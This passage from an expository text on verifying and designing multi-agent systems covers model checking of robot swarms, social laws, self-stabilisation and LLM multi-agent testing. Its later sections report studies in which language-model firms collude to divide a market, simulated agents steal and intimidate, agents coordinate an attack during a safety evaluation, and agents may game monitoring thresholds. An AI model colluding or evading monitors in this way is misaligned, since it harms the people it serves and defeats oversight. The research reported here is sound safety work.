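Giving that responsibility to one programmer, along with permission to change any file, worked much better, though results were still uneven with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to combine this safety lead with a written safety specification, which the project manager drew up before dividing the work. Teams with both detected about as many sepsis cases as a single agent given an extra safety reminder, both on average and in their worst runs. The lead's instruction is addressed to one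 agent, but the lead can follow it only by testing the programmers' combined work.

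## Checking the behaviour of the whole group

When a claim about a group does not follow from claims about its members, someone has to check the group itself, as the safety leads do on the sepsis teams. Running the group and watching it covers only the situations that somebody tries. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues therefore argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019) that testing and simulation alone are not enough to certify autonomous robots. Model checking, which examines all the states of a finite model, covers every possible run, but only of a simplified version of the group.

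### Searching every possible run

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and determines whether every run of the system has a given property. The description consists of *states* and *transitions*. For two robots on a grid, a state records where each robot is and which way it faces, and a transition is a step that their rules allow. If a rule includes a random choice, several transitions lead out of the same state, and the checker follows them all.

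The designer writes the property in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G *p* means that *p* is true now and at all later times, and F *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later time. "No two robots ever collide" is written as G (no collision). G F *p* means that at every time, *p* is true then or later, so *p* is true infinitely often.

To check a safety property, the checker works outwards from the starting states until it has found every state the system can reach, and looks for a bad one. To check a liveness property, it looks for a loop in which the good event never happens. This is enough because any endless run of a finite model must eventually repeat a state, so if the robots can put off the good event forever, they can do so by going round such a loop. The jam in the doorway is the shortest possible loop, a state that leads only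 to itself. When the checker finds a violation, it prints the run that violates the property as a counterexample.

### A rule that works for two robots but not for three

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked the *alpha algorithm*, a rule meant to keep a swarm of robots together by radio. A robot drives straight ahead as long as at least α other robots are in range. If the number falls below α, the robot turns round. Once it is back in contact, it makes a random turn so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself.

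In the basic model, the robots moved on a small square grid whose opposite edges connect. Each could detect others in the eight squares around it, and α was 1. The required property was that every robot is in contact infinitely often, which means a robot could lose the others temporarily but not permanently.

For two robots moving in step, the property held on every grid from 5×5 to 8×8, and each check took less than a second. For three robots, it failed every time. In one counterexample on the 5×5 grid, robots 1 and 2 drive north in the same column, while robot 3 starts in the next column facing south. (Row 4 is next to row 0 because the edges connect.)

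| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | row 0, north | row 1, north | row 0, south |
| 1 | row 1, north | row 2, north | row 4, south |
| 2 | row 2, north | row 3, north | row 0, north |
| 3 | row 3, north | row 4, north | row 1, north |
| 7 | row 2, north | row 3, north | row 0, north |

After one step, robot 3 is out of range. It turns round, as the rule requires, but by then it is two rows behind robot 1, and all three robots drive at the same speed. Robots 1 and 2 don't turn back because each still has the other in range. The state at step 7 is the same as at step 2, so the chase can go on forever. All three robots follow their rule, so premise 3 of the argument from individual constraints is false for this requirement.

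Neither doubling the radio range nor raising α to 2 helped. With α at 2, all three robots could end up driving in the same direction, each looking for a second neighbour without finding one. A separate simulation reproduced the failures for both values of α. According to Dixon and colleagues, the flaw was already known, which is some evidence that the grid model was realistic enough to reveal real problems.

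The result for two robots depends on how the model treats time. When the robots moved one after another instead of in step, even two could lose contact permanently. Dixon and colleagues discount these failures because the models either let one robot take hundreds of steps before the other moved, or made a robot wait its turn before it could react to losing contact. Real robots running the algorithm behave almost as if they moved in step. This is a sensible reason to prefer the synchronous model, but it rests on knowledge of the robots that the model checker cannot confirm.

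### Too many joint states

Each robot on the 5×5 grid can be in 200 states, since there are 25 squares, four directions and two modes (driving normally or looking for the swarm). Two robots have up to 40,000 joint states and three have up to 8 million. Some checks with three robots took more than an hour.

In general, N robots with s states each have sᴺ joint states. For ten robots with 256 states each, that is

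256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

A computer that examined a billion of these per second would need about 38 million years.

Symmetry reduces the number of states to search. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) describe robots' positions relative to a reference instead of by fixed coordinates, so arrangements that differ only by a shift across the grid count as one. On a 5×5 grid, this can divide the number of states by 25. Swapping identical robots also leaves the group unchanged, so counting those arrangements as one can divide the number by a further 3.6 million for ten robots. With both reductions, the search would take about five months instead of 38 million years, but adding an eleventh robot would extend it to nearly ten years.

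Some model checkers also represent huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, used such a program on their own model of the alpha algorithm. It checked a system of five robots, with 2.76 × 10³⁴ states, in just over three minutes, but ran out of time with seven. Coppola's proof for pattern-forming robots largely avoided the problem by examining 256 local views instead of joint states, but few rules allow this.

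### Every group size at once

Checking that a property holds for five robots does not prove that it holds for fifty. *Parameterised verification* is the problem of determining whether a property holds for groups of every size. Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can solve this problem for all systems.

No algorithm can check, for every system of agents, whether a property holds for groups of every size. A row of simple agents can work as a computer, with each agent serving as one memory cell. Suppose a group of n agents runs a program and gives up if the program needs more than n cells. A program that eventually finishes uses a limited amount of memory, so a large enough group will complete it. The property "no group of any size ever completes the program" is therefore true exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could check this property for every system could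 also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible.

For some kinds of group, however, there is a *cutoff*, a size c such that the property either holds for every group of c or more agents or fails for all of them. Checking the groups up to size c then settles the question for all sizes.

To find a cutoff, Kouvaros and Lomuscio model one robot exactly and replace the others with a list of the states that at least one of them is in. The list omits how many robots are in each state, so three robots in states A, A and B give the same list as 300 robots spread over A and B. There are finitely many such lists, so a single finite model covers swarms of every size.

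When one of these other robots moves from A to C, the list doesn't determine whether any robot remains in A, so the model allows both possibilities. The model therefore includes everything a real swarm could do, and perhaps some things no swarm could. If the property holds in this model, it holds for every swarm. If it fails, the counterexample may be impossible in reality, so the method then looks for a size at which a real swarm can do everything relevant that the model allows, and checks that extra robots could never block any of this behaviour. A size that passes both tests is a cutoff. The search may never end, because some swarms have no cutoff.

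For the alpha algorithm on a 5×5 grid, the search took about nine minutes and found a cutoff of three. The property failed for three robots, so it fails for every swarm of three or more. Adding robots therefore cannot fix the rule, even though a larger swarm might seem easier for a lost robot to rejoin.

This failure is easy to understand once found. All the robots start on one square. If one drives west and the rest drive east, the lone robot loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed forever, however large the group is. The model lets robots share a square, and the method could not handle collision avoidance. Anyone who spotted this example could have shown that the rule fails without using the cutoff. But no number of examples can prove that a rule always works, so cutoffs are most valuable for rules that are correct.

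### Counting robots instead of following them

A *macroscopic* model records only how many robots are in each state. For 100 robots with six possible states each, this reduces the number of cases from more than 10⁷⁷ to about 97 million. The model gives each change of state a probability, such as the chance that a searching robot finds an object in the next second. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate how likely the swarm is to reach a given outcome.

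These models usually leave out where the robots are. Dixon and colleagues describe a model of a foraging swarm in which robots are either resting or searching for food, but their locations are not included. Such a model could not have revealed the robot that trails two squares behind the others forever. These models also typically give every searching robot the same chance of meeting another robot, which is reasonable if the robots are well mixed but not if half of them are crowded around a door.

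Most swarm models, including the grids, also simplify physical motion and continuous time. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) instead uses models in which quantities change continuously between sudden events. Its robots have to synchronise their flashes. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1, and when the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets it to 0. All the other robots then multiply their own clocks by a fixed number, such as 1.3, or reset them to 0 if the result would be 1 or more. Robots that are nearly ready to flash therefore jump ahead and join in.

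After several improvements to the method, a computer proved in under four minutes that 280 robots synchronise. But the proof covered only one starting value for each clock, which makes it little more general than a single simulation. When each clock could start anywhere in a range a hundredth of a cycle wide, the method worked for two robots but ran out of time for three. Small differences in the starting values can change which robot flashes first, and the number of possible sequences soon becomes unmanageable. A claim to have verified hundreds of robots therefore means little without knowing how many starting conditions the proof covers.

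### A cloakroom run by robots

Engineers who cannot prove what a whole swarm will do can still collect evidence from several methods. AERoS, the assurance process that Abeywickrama and colleagues published in 2023, organises this evidence for a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. Existing safety standards for robots cover individual machines, so AERoS starts from hazards to the whole operation, such as a blocked passage. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, specifying the data and test conditions, designing the robots' behaviour, verifying it, and deploying the swarm. If engineers find a problem at any stage, they can return to an earlier one. Each stage produces evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim that the swarm is safe.

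Some of the requirements are individual constraints, such as driving at less than 0.25 m/s within three metres of a guest. Others apply only to the swarm as a whole. For example, the swarm must come within two metres of a person fewer than ten times in total in 1,000 seconds, and must have fewer than 10% of its robots standing still outside the delivery area at any time. The recommended method depends on the requirement. A faulty wheel is hard to describe in a formal model, so physical tests or simulations may be better for motor faults. A probabilistic model is better for working out how long robots stand still. AERoS organises evidence but does not itself prove anything. The 2023 paper doesn't work through the whole process for a single swarm.

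In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) then checked some of these requirements in four ways. Five robots wandered at random around a square arena 3.7 metres wide, looking for three carriers to take to a deposit area. No robot was supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one at a time was supposed to be in the amber zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a simulator with realistic physics and five with real robots, each lasting about 200 seconds. They also used the simulation data to build macroscopic models for a probabilistic model checker.

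Robots entered the red zone at every level, but the two more realistic levels differed in how long they stayed there:

| Average time per trial | Realistic simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement about the red zone justifies spending money on a repair. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to keep away from it. The differences are a warning, because if the rule had allowed two robots in the amber zone for up to 20 seconds, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in reality, at least on average. Both sets of trials were small, and the cameras sometimes lost track of the real robots.

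The formal models are also not fully independent of the simulations, because their numbers came from averages over the simulated trials. The checker's exhaustive search therefore could not reveal anything that was absent from the simulations or lost in the averaging. The models did help with the design. In those based on the simple simulator, robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, which could lead to livelock, so the researchers plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

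Abeywickrama and colleagues chose requirements that they thought nobody could predict from the robots' programs alone. This is doubtful for the red zone, because a single robot wandering at random with no instruction about the exit will eventually drive in front of it. The limit on the amber zone is a better example of a group requirement, because whether a robot may enter depends on where the others are.

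### Agents whose rules nobody can write down

Model checking needs a complete description of what each agent may do next. No description of a language-model agent is both complete and short enough to use, because the agent's response depends on all the text it has read. If it can read 100,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. Exhaustive testing worked for the naming game only because the game had so few possible histories.

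A designer can still model-check the ordinary software around the agents, such as permissions and payment systems, by assuming that each agent may take any permitted action at any time. If no refund can exceed the limit under that assumption, none will exceed it whichever language model the agents use. But this works only for requirements that hold whatever the agents choose. It can't establish that the agents will give honest advice or finish their work. The designer also can't rely on a cutoff, a group size beyond which extra agents add no new behaviour, because proving that one exists requires knowing everything an agent could do.

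The practice of checking the assembled group at increasing levels of realism does carry over. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, set out how to do this in work supported by the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend four stages:

1. Simple simulations that require the agents to coordinate or make trade-offs.
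2. Tests under realistic conditions but in complete isolation from the outside world.
3. A small pilot in real use, with extra safeguards and more human supervision.
4. Full deployment with continued monitoring.

Simulation is the main way to test a group before deployment, because asking each agent separate questions would not reveal how its behaviour changes after several rounds of interaction with others. The environment can be artificial, but the agents need the same models, instructions and tools they will have in use. Testers can vary the number of agents, cut off communication, withhold information from some agents or add one that malfunctions. They can also reword the instructions without changing their meaning. If the group then behaves very differently, it may also be unreliable in practice.

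*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the institute prepared for the government in 2026, adds detailed advice on deliberately causing faults. Testers might make one agent unavailable, corrupt a result as one agent passes it to the next, or have two tools return contradictory answers. They then check whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. The report recommends testing human supervisors in the same way, by slipping known errors into the work they are asked to approve and counting how many they catch.

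### What tests of a whole system can miss

Rare failures are the hardest to find. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A company that used the system 10,000 times a day might then see 30 failures daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Reid and colleagues therefore advise testers to create difficult conditions as well as repeating ordinary runs. This finds more problems, but it doesn't establish how often they would occur in normal use.

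Simulations may also be unrealistic in ways that matter. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations. If 1% of simulated runs fail and the factor is five, the designer plans for 5%. Choosing a large enough factor is hard. In the cloakroom, real robots crowded the amber zone for four times as long as simulated ones. A safety factor also can't account for a failure that never appeared in the simulation, because multiplying a failure rate of zero still gives zero.

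Even a realistic test may measure the wrong thing. Reid and colleagues give the example of judging coordination by the number of messages in which agents agree, which would give an excellent score to a group that had conformed to a mistaken majority. Testers often use another language model to assess the transcripts because there are too many for people to read. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing its assessments with human ones, and repeating the comparison after any meaningful change to the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such a model may make the same mistakes as the agents it assesses. A pilot can also give misleading results, because its extra supervisors may correct problems that would go unnoticed later.

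It may be unclear which agents belong to the system. Suppose a company tests its customer-service agents thoroughly with human customers. If a customer then sends an AI agent to negotiate a refund, the group includes a member that the company has never tested and cannot inspect. Agents also adapt to one another, so a group that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June. The 2026 report concludes that there is a wide gap between what testers can evaluate in advance and what happens in use, and calls for new methods and standards.

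This also makes it hard to decide who may approve such a system. Risk assessors normally want a complete list of what a system will do, which doesn't exist for a team of general-purpose agents. Companies often respond by restricting the agents to a few narrow tasks, which makes approval possible but makes the agents much less useful. The report raises two alternatives. Assessors could approve the agents' plans one at a time, or treat an agent like an apprentice and let evidence of its reliability build up over time. That evidence applies to the group that produced it, so the company would have to reconsider it after changing the model, the instructions or the members of the team.

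## Rules derived from the outcome wanted for the group

Testing can reveal that a group's rules fail, but it doesn't supply better ones. Designers can also start with the outcome they want from the group and derive what each agent must do. If the derivation is sound, premise 3 of the argument from individual constraints is true by design. Designers still have to find suitable rules, and the agents still have to follow them.

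### Social laws

In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, point out that no single programmer could plan for all of them. If the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might have to negotiate at every step. A *social law* such as "keep to the right of the path" avoids head-on collisions without a central planner or negotiation. Each programmer gives up some options but can rely on the other robots to stay within the same limits.

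A constraint is a pair (a, φ), which says that no agent may perform action a in a state where φ is true. A social law ℓ is a set of constraints, at most one for each action. T(s, a, ℓ) is the set of states an agent could end up in after performing a in state s under that law. With no traffic law, a robot that turns left at a junction could end up in the next aisle or in a collision, but a suitable law rules out the collision. A stricter law makes the effects of the remaining actions more predictable, but leaves agents fewer actions to choose from.

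To exclude laws that forbid too much, such as "never move", the designer lists *focal states*, the states that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a legal plan that is certain to reach s₂, whatever legal actions the other agents take.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed law, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof describes an agent that must pass through a row of gates. Any one of three actions can open each gate, but an action works only if the law forbids its opposite. The law's designer therefore has to choose one action from each pair of opposites, and a choice that opens one gate may keep a later one shut. With 50 pairs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

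A designer needs to find the law only once, so a slow search may be acceptable. The problem also becomes much easier if an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as position and arm angle, and only a few constraints affect each component.

### Traffic laws for a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed laws by hand for robots on a square grid of n rows and n columns. Under the simplest, all the robots follow one another around a single loop that passes through every square. The robots can't collide, and each passes every destination within n² steps. But on a grid 100 squares wide, a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it.

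A more flexible law is designed for robots that can see others one square away. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first, and in a tie the robot on the column has priority. If robots simply gave way to the right, they would quickly deadlock. Robots may turn only a few times before leaving the streets for the block that contains their destination. Inside a block, they follow a prescribed route with a compulsory wait, which keeps them from catching up with each other.

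This law also rules out collisions. If a trip takes t steps on an empty grid, a robot can complete it in about t + 2n steps, so it takes about three times as long to cross a large grid as it would alone. The robot uses little extra energy, because it can switch off its engine during the wait. If starting again takes only 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, the designer can drop the required wait, and the robot then takes about 1.5 times as long as it would alone. Better acceleration may therefore be more useful than an elaborate communication system.

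The theorem requires a very sparse population, with the number of robots roughly proportional to the square root of n, but it leaves each programmer free to choose destinations and the order of visits. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) use this kind of freedom as a criterion for choosing among useful laws. They look for one that constrains agents as little as possible, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change.

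### When some agents disobey

These theorems assume that every agent obeys the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that this assumption is natural if one designer supplies all the agents, but that following some laws might be irrational if there are several designers.

In *Robust Normative Systems* (2008), Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge analyse how much disobedience a law can tolerate. They consider which agents must comply for the law to achieve its purpose, which agents' compliance is enough whatever the rest do, and what proportion of the population has to comply.

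Suppose ten robots share a circuit that trips if more than eight charge at once, and a law forbids charging during the day. The circuit is safe as long as any two robots obey. A law about one-way streets is far more fragile, since one robot driving the wrong way can cause a collision. Both laws work if everyone complies, so a proof that assumes full compliance doesn't distinguish between them. If one robot draws as much current as two others, the charging law might work only if the large robot or any two of the others obey. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also let designers use a logical formula to state which robots must comply.

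### A building turned into traffic rules

A computer can sometimes derive the rules from a picture of the result. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal did this for TERMES, a team of climbing robots, in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014). The user specifies a structure made of identical bricks. Each robot carries one brick at a time, senses only its immediate surroundings and can climb only one brick's height in a single step. It can't fit a brick into a gap between two others.

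Before work starts, a program called a compiler turns the planned structure into a map of one-way routes from an entrance to an exit. Each robot carries a brick along these routes. It may add the brick to a stack that is still too low, but only if the neighbouring stacks on the route are at suitable heights. This rule keeps the robots from creating a step too high to climb or a gap they cannot fill. After adding its brick, a robot leaves the structure, fetches another and starts again.

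The robots get the information they need from the bricks already in place, so they don't need data on what the others are doing or how many there are. Werfel and colleagues proved that robots following these rules complete the structure regardless of their number or the order in which they act. The researchers demonstrated the method with three physical robots.

The derivation works because the compiler considers the whole structure in advance. If it can't find a suitable set of routes, it rejects the design, even if a more flexible team could build it. The proof also assumes that robots follow the rules. A robot that broke down on a narrow one-way stretch would block every robot behind it.

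### Recovering from any state

A *self-stabilising* program is one that brings a system back to acceptable behaviour from any state whatever, including one that a fault has scrambled. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974). In one of Dijkstra's examples, machines in a ring must take turns using something that only one may use at a time. Each machine stores a number and can read the number of the machine before it. With four machines and the numbers 0 to 3, the rules are:

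- Machine 0 has the turn if its number equals that of machine 3. It ends its turn by adding 1 to its own number, going from 3 back to 0.
- Any other machine has the turn if its number differs from that of the machine before it. It ends its turn by copying that number.

Suppose a fault leaves the machines with the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 1, and they then act one at a time:

| Numbers of machines 0 to 3 | Machines that have the turn | Machine that acts next |
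|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2, 0, 3, 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0, 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |

From the fifth row on, exactly one machine has the turn, and the turn passes round the ring forever. The ring eventually settles into this pattern from every starting state. Only machine 0 creates new numbers, and the other three can hold at most three of the four possible numbers, so machine 0 reaches a number that none of the others has as it counts upwards. It cannot act again until that number has travelled all the way round, and by then all four machines agree.

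The designer gave machine 0 a different rule from the rest, which breaks the symmetry that prevents identical machines from electing a leader. The program also doesn't guarantee safety during recovery. In the first four rows, several machines have the turn at once, which would be unacceptable if having the turn meant driving into a narrow aisle.

*MacroSwarm* (Aguzzi, Casadei and Viroli, 2024) applies self-stabilisation to robot swarms. A designer writes one program for the whole swarm by combining ready-made blocks for tasks such as flocking and forming patterns. Every robot runs a copy of the program in repeated rounds. In each round, it reads its sensors and its neighbours' latest messages, computes a response, then moves and sends its own message.

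One basic block calculates each robot's distance from a source, such as a charging station. The source reports 0. Every other robot takes each neighbour's reported distance, adds the distance to that neighbour and keeps the smallest total. Four robots in a line, ten metres apart, with the source at the left end, settle on 0, 10, 20 and 30. If the right-hand robot becomes the source instead, and all four update together, their values change to

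(20, 10, 20, 0) → (20, 30, 10, 0) → (40, 20, 10, 0) → (30, 20, 10, 0)

The robots don't need to be told that the source has moved, because their calculations correct themselves. Aguzzi and colleagues use this self-stabilisation to derive formal guarantees of resilience for a significant portion of their library. But the values are certain to settle only after the surroundings stop changing, and until then a robot may steer by a wrong value.

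### Letting a simulator choose the rules

For many tasks, nobody knows how to derive the rules mathematically, but the designer can write a formula that scores the group's result and have a computer search for rules for individual agents that produce a high score. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues did this in *AutoMoDe* (2014) for e-pucks, the robots used in the anchor experiments. Their program assembles each robot's controller from ready-made behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or approaching neighbours, and conditions for switching between them. It tests many combinations in simulation and keeps the best.

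The researchers also used the same simulator to evolve a neural network, which could produce a much wider range of behaviour. The network did better than the assembled controllers in simulation but worse on real robots, where it lost more of its performance. A more flexible method can end up relying on details of the simulator that don't exist in reality. Restricting the search to a few sensible behaviours limits this, much as a simple curve may predict new data better than one that passes through every old point.

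This kind of design starts from the desired group outcome but does not guarantee it. The chosen rules are the ones that scored best in simulated trials, so someone still has to check the assembled group.

### Rules that belong to the group

All these methods place the rules inside the agents. Designers can also put some rules in an *institution*, meaning a set of rules together with whatever records, judges or enforces them from outside the agents. A quota of eight charging robots is a simple example. An inspector can't check it by watching one robot, as with the limit on the amber zone by the fire exit.

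An institution can also change which action benefits an agent most. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each. If they sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

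The players could also use a mediator that cooperates for both if both delegate their decisions to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested such arrangements with six language models in four games of this kind. Without an institution, the models consistently defected when they played only once. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, ahead of reputation systems and repeated play. Cooperation under these institutions increased further in a simulated population where more successful strategies spread.

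In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market in which 18 self-interested agents had to trade for goods they couldn't produce. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Programmed cheats joined the market from round 51 on. The table shows the total benefit for the average honest agent under six arrangements.

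| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Regulator with automatic penalties | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty | 271 | 1,130 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

The mediator did best because neither side could cheat in a trade that both had delegated to it. A punisher lost one unit for every three it took from the offender, so each agent preferred to leave the punishing to others. Contracts did worse here than in CoopEval, apparently because signing took several steps. The agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

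Institutions that work for people may not work for language models. In experiments where people decide how much to contribute to a common fund, allowing punishment raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option lowered the contributions of simulated agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

### Fines in a simulated market

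The most detailed of these experiments on collusion is by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*. Two language-model agents run competing firms that sell the same two products. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each product to make. This is a *Cournot market*, in which the total quantity Q determines the price. In the earlier experiment that they set out to replicate, the price of each product was

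P = 100 − Q/2

Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms sell both products at about 63.3, and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, both can charge 70 and earn 1,800. Like the sellers that matched one another's prices, the firms can divide the products this way without exchanging messages.

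The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored quantities and market shares and imposed penalties according to a published scheme. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, and in extreme cases a temporary suspension. It could regain good standing by competing again. A five-point scale from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market.

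| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban lowered the average score of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The penalties lowered the score for all three models and all three mixed pairs. They did not eliminate collusion, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

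Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which penalties should deter a selfish firm:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected cost of the penalty. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round. If a firm faces a penalty half the time, the penalty has to cost at least 711.

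The program penalised high market concentration and specialisation, which the collusion score also measures. The experiment therefore shows that the agents responded to the penalties, but not that they would compete in ways the program didn't monitor. The researchers tested only markets with two firms, and they acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

### Refusing, recording and punishing

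Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared preventing harm with punishing it afterwards. They simulated a town of ten agents, all based on a Grok model, that could work, vote and trade but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. They tested their own system, CoordX, which stores every action as a signed entry in a shared record and can refuse an action before it takes effect.

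When the system blocked all four kinds of offence, agents attempted them 124 times across eight runs and never succeeded. In one of these runs, only three agents survived. The others ran out of energy, and agents in this version of the town often stopped recharging even when they had the means to continue. Preventing harmful acts gave the town a safety property but did not ensure that it would keep going.

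In other runs, the system allowed a limited number of each offence. The agents never exceeded these quotas, but in one run they used up the quota for intimidation and turned to punching. Signing every action without refusing or punishing any made no clear difference.

Punishment depended on offences being reported and proved. When agents could file reports from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of them, compared with 42% when proof was left to chance at rates taken from Australian crime statistics. Over five runs of each setup, the agents committed 118 offences with the record and 154 without it. They may have been responding partly to being told in their instructions that the record would prove every reported crime.

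The penalties were too weak to meet Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition. An offender gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Victims or witnesses reported only about a third of offences, so even if every report were proven, the expected penalty would be about 69 points. But one agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the offences and might not have responded to larger penalties either. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. After a penalty, it typically offended again within an hour of simulated time.

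### Changing the system or the agents

Many of these researchers conclude that safety depends mainly on how the system is designed. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that even well-aligned agents can ruin a shared resource. A companion to the market study, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), proposes shifting the main effort from software engineering to designing incentives, monitoring and sanctions.

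Others expect better training of individual agents to remove much of the problem, and there is evidence for this too. Teams of Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly as ethical as a single agent on most tasks, although later models did not improve steadily. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of an incident in which agents coordinated an attack during a safety evaluation. The model from the incident began the attack in 83% of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%.

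The failure of the written ban on collusion is weak evidence against this view, because the ban was a paragraph in the firms' instructions and nobody had trained the models to follow it. Similarly, Anchor was following a profile that specified conflict, so its behaviour is better evidence of how instructions affect an agent than of what training can achieve.

Training has a different weakness, because its benefits depend on other people's choices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that training agents to be considerate can help when model providers and users choose to deploy it. A company whose agents negotiate with strangers' agents can't make that choice for the strangers. Tewolde and colleagues add that agents under pressure to earn more may lose their considerate habits. Greater reasoning ability doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment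 that Ng and Shen cite, ordinary language models gave a common fund between 69% and 94% of what they could, but models trained to reason gave only 27% to 63%.

Institutions have limits that better agents could overcome. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that if contracts can't distinguish all the relevant future situations, some loss of welfare remains under any common mechanism. For instance, a contract between two delivery firms might not mention a closed bridge. An agent that gives weight to the other firm's interests could still help, although the contract doesn't require it. The shared record in the simulated town has a similar limit. It can detect that an entry is a punch and refuse it, but it can't detect whether a permitted message is misleading.

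The two approaches are therefore compatible, and *Agentic Microphysics* treats designing protocols as work to do alongside aligning individual models. The dispute is mostly about which to prioritise, and that depends on the setting. A developer that supplies every agent in a team can train and test them together. When agents have different owners, a rule that the system can enforce is more dependable, provided that a simple program can recognise a violation.

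### Institutions are made of agents and rules too

One might object that an institution only moves the problem, because someone or something has to run it. If we can't infer good group behaviour from good members, a regulator just adds one more member to the group. The regulator may be faulty or have interests of its own.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them host the system that blocked offences and judged reports. When the host was honest, no offences occurred. When the researchers programmed the host to favour its own agents, it let 71 of their offences through and upheld none of the 42 reports against them. It also upheld all 55 false reports from its agents, and punished innocent agents each time. The other organisations' agents kept filing reports and never proposed expelling any of the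 host's agents.

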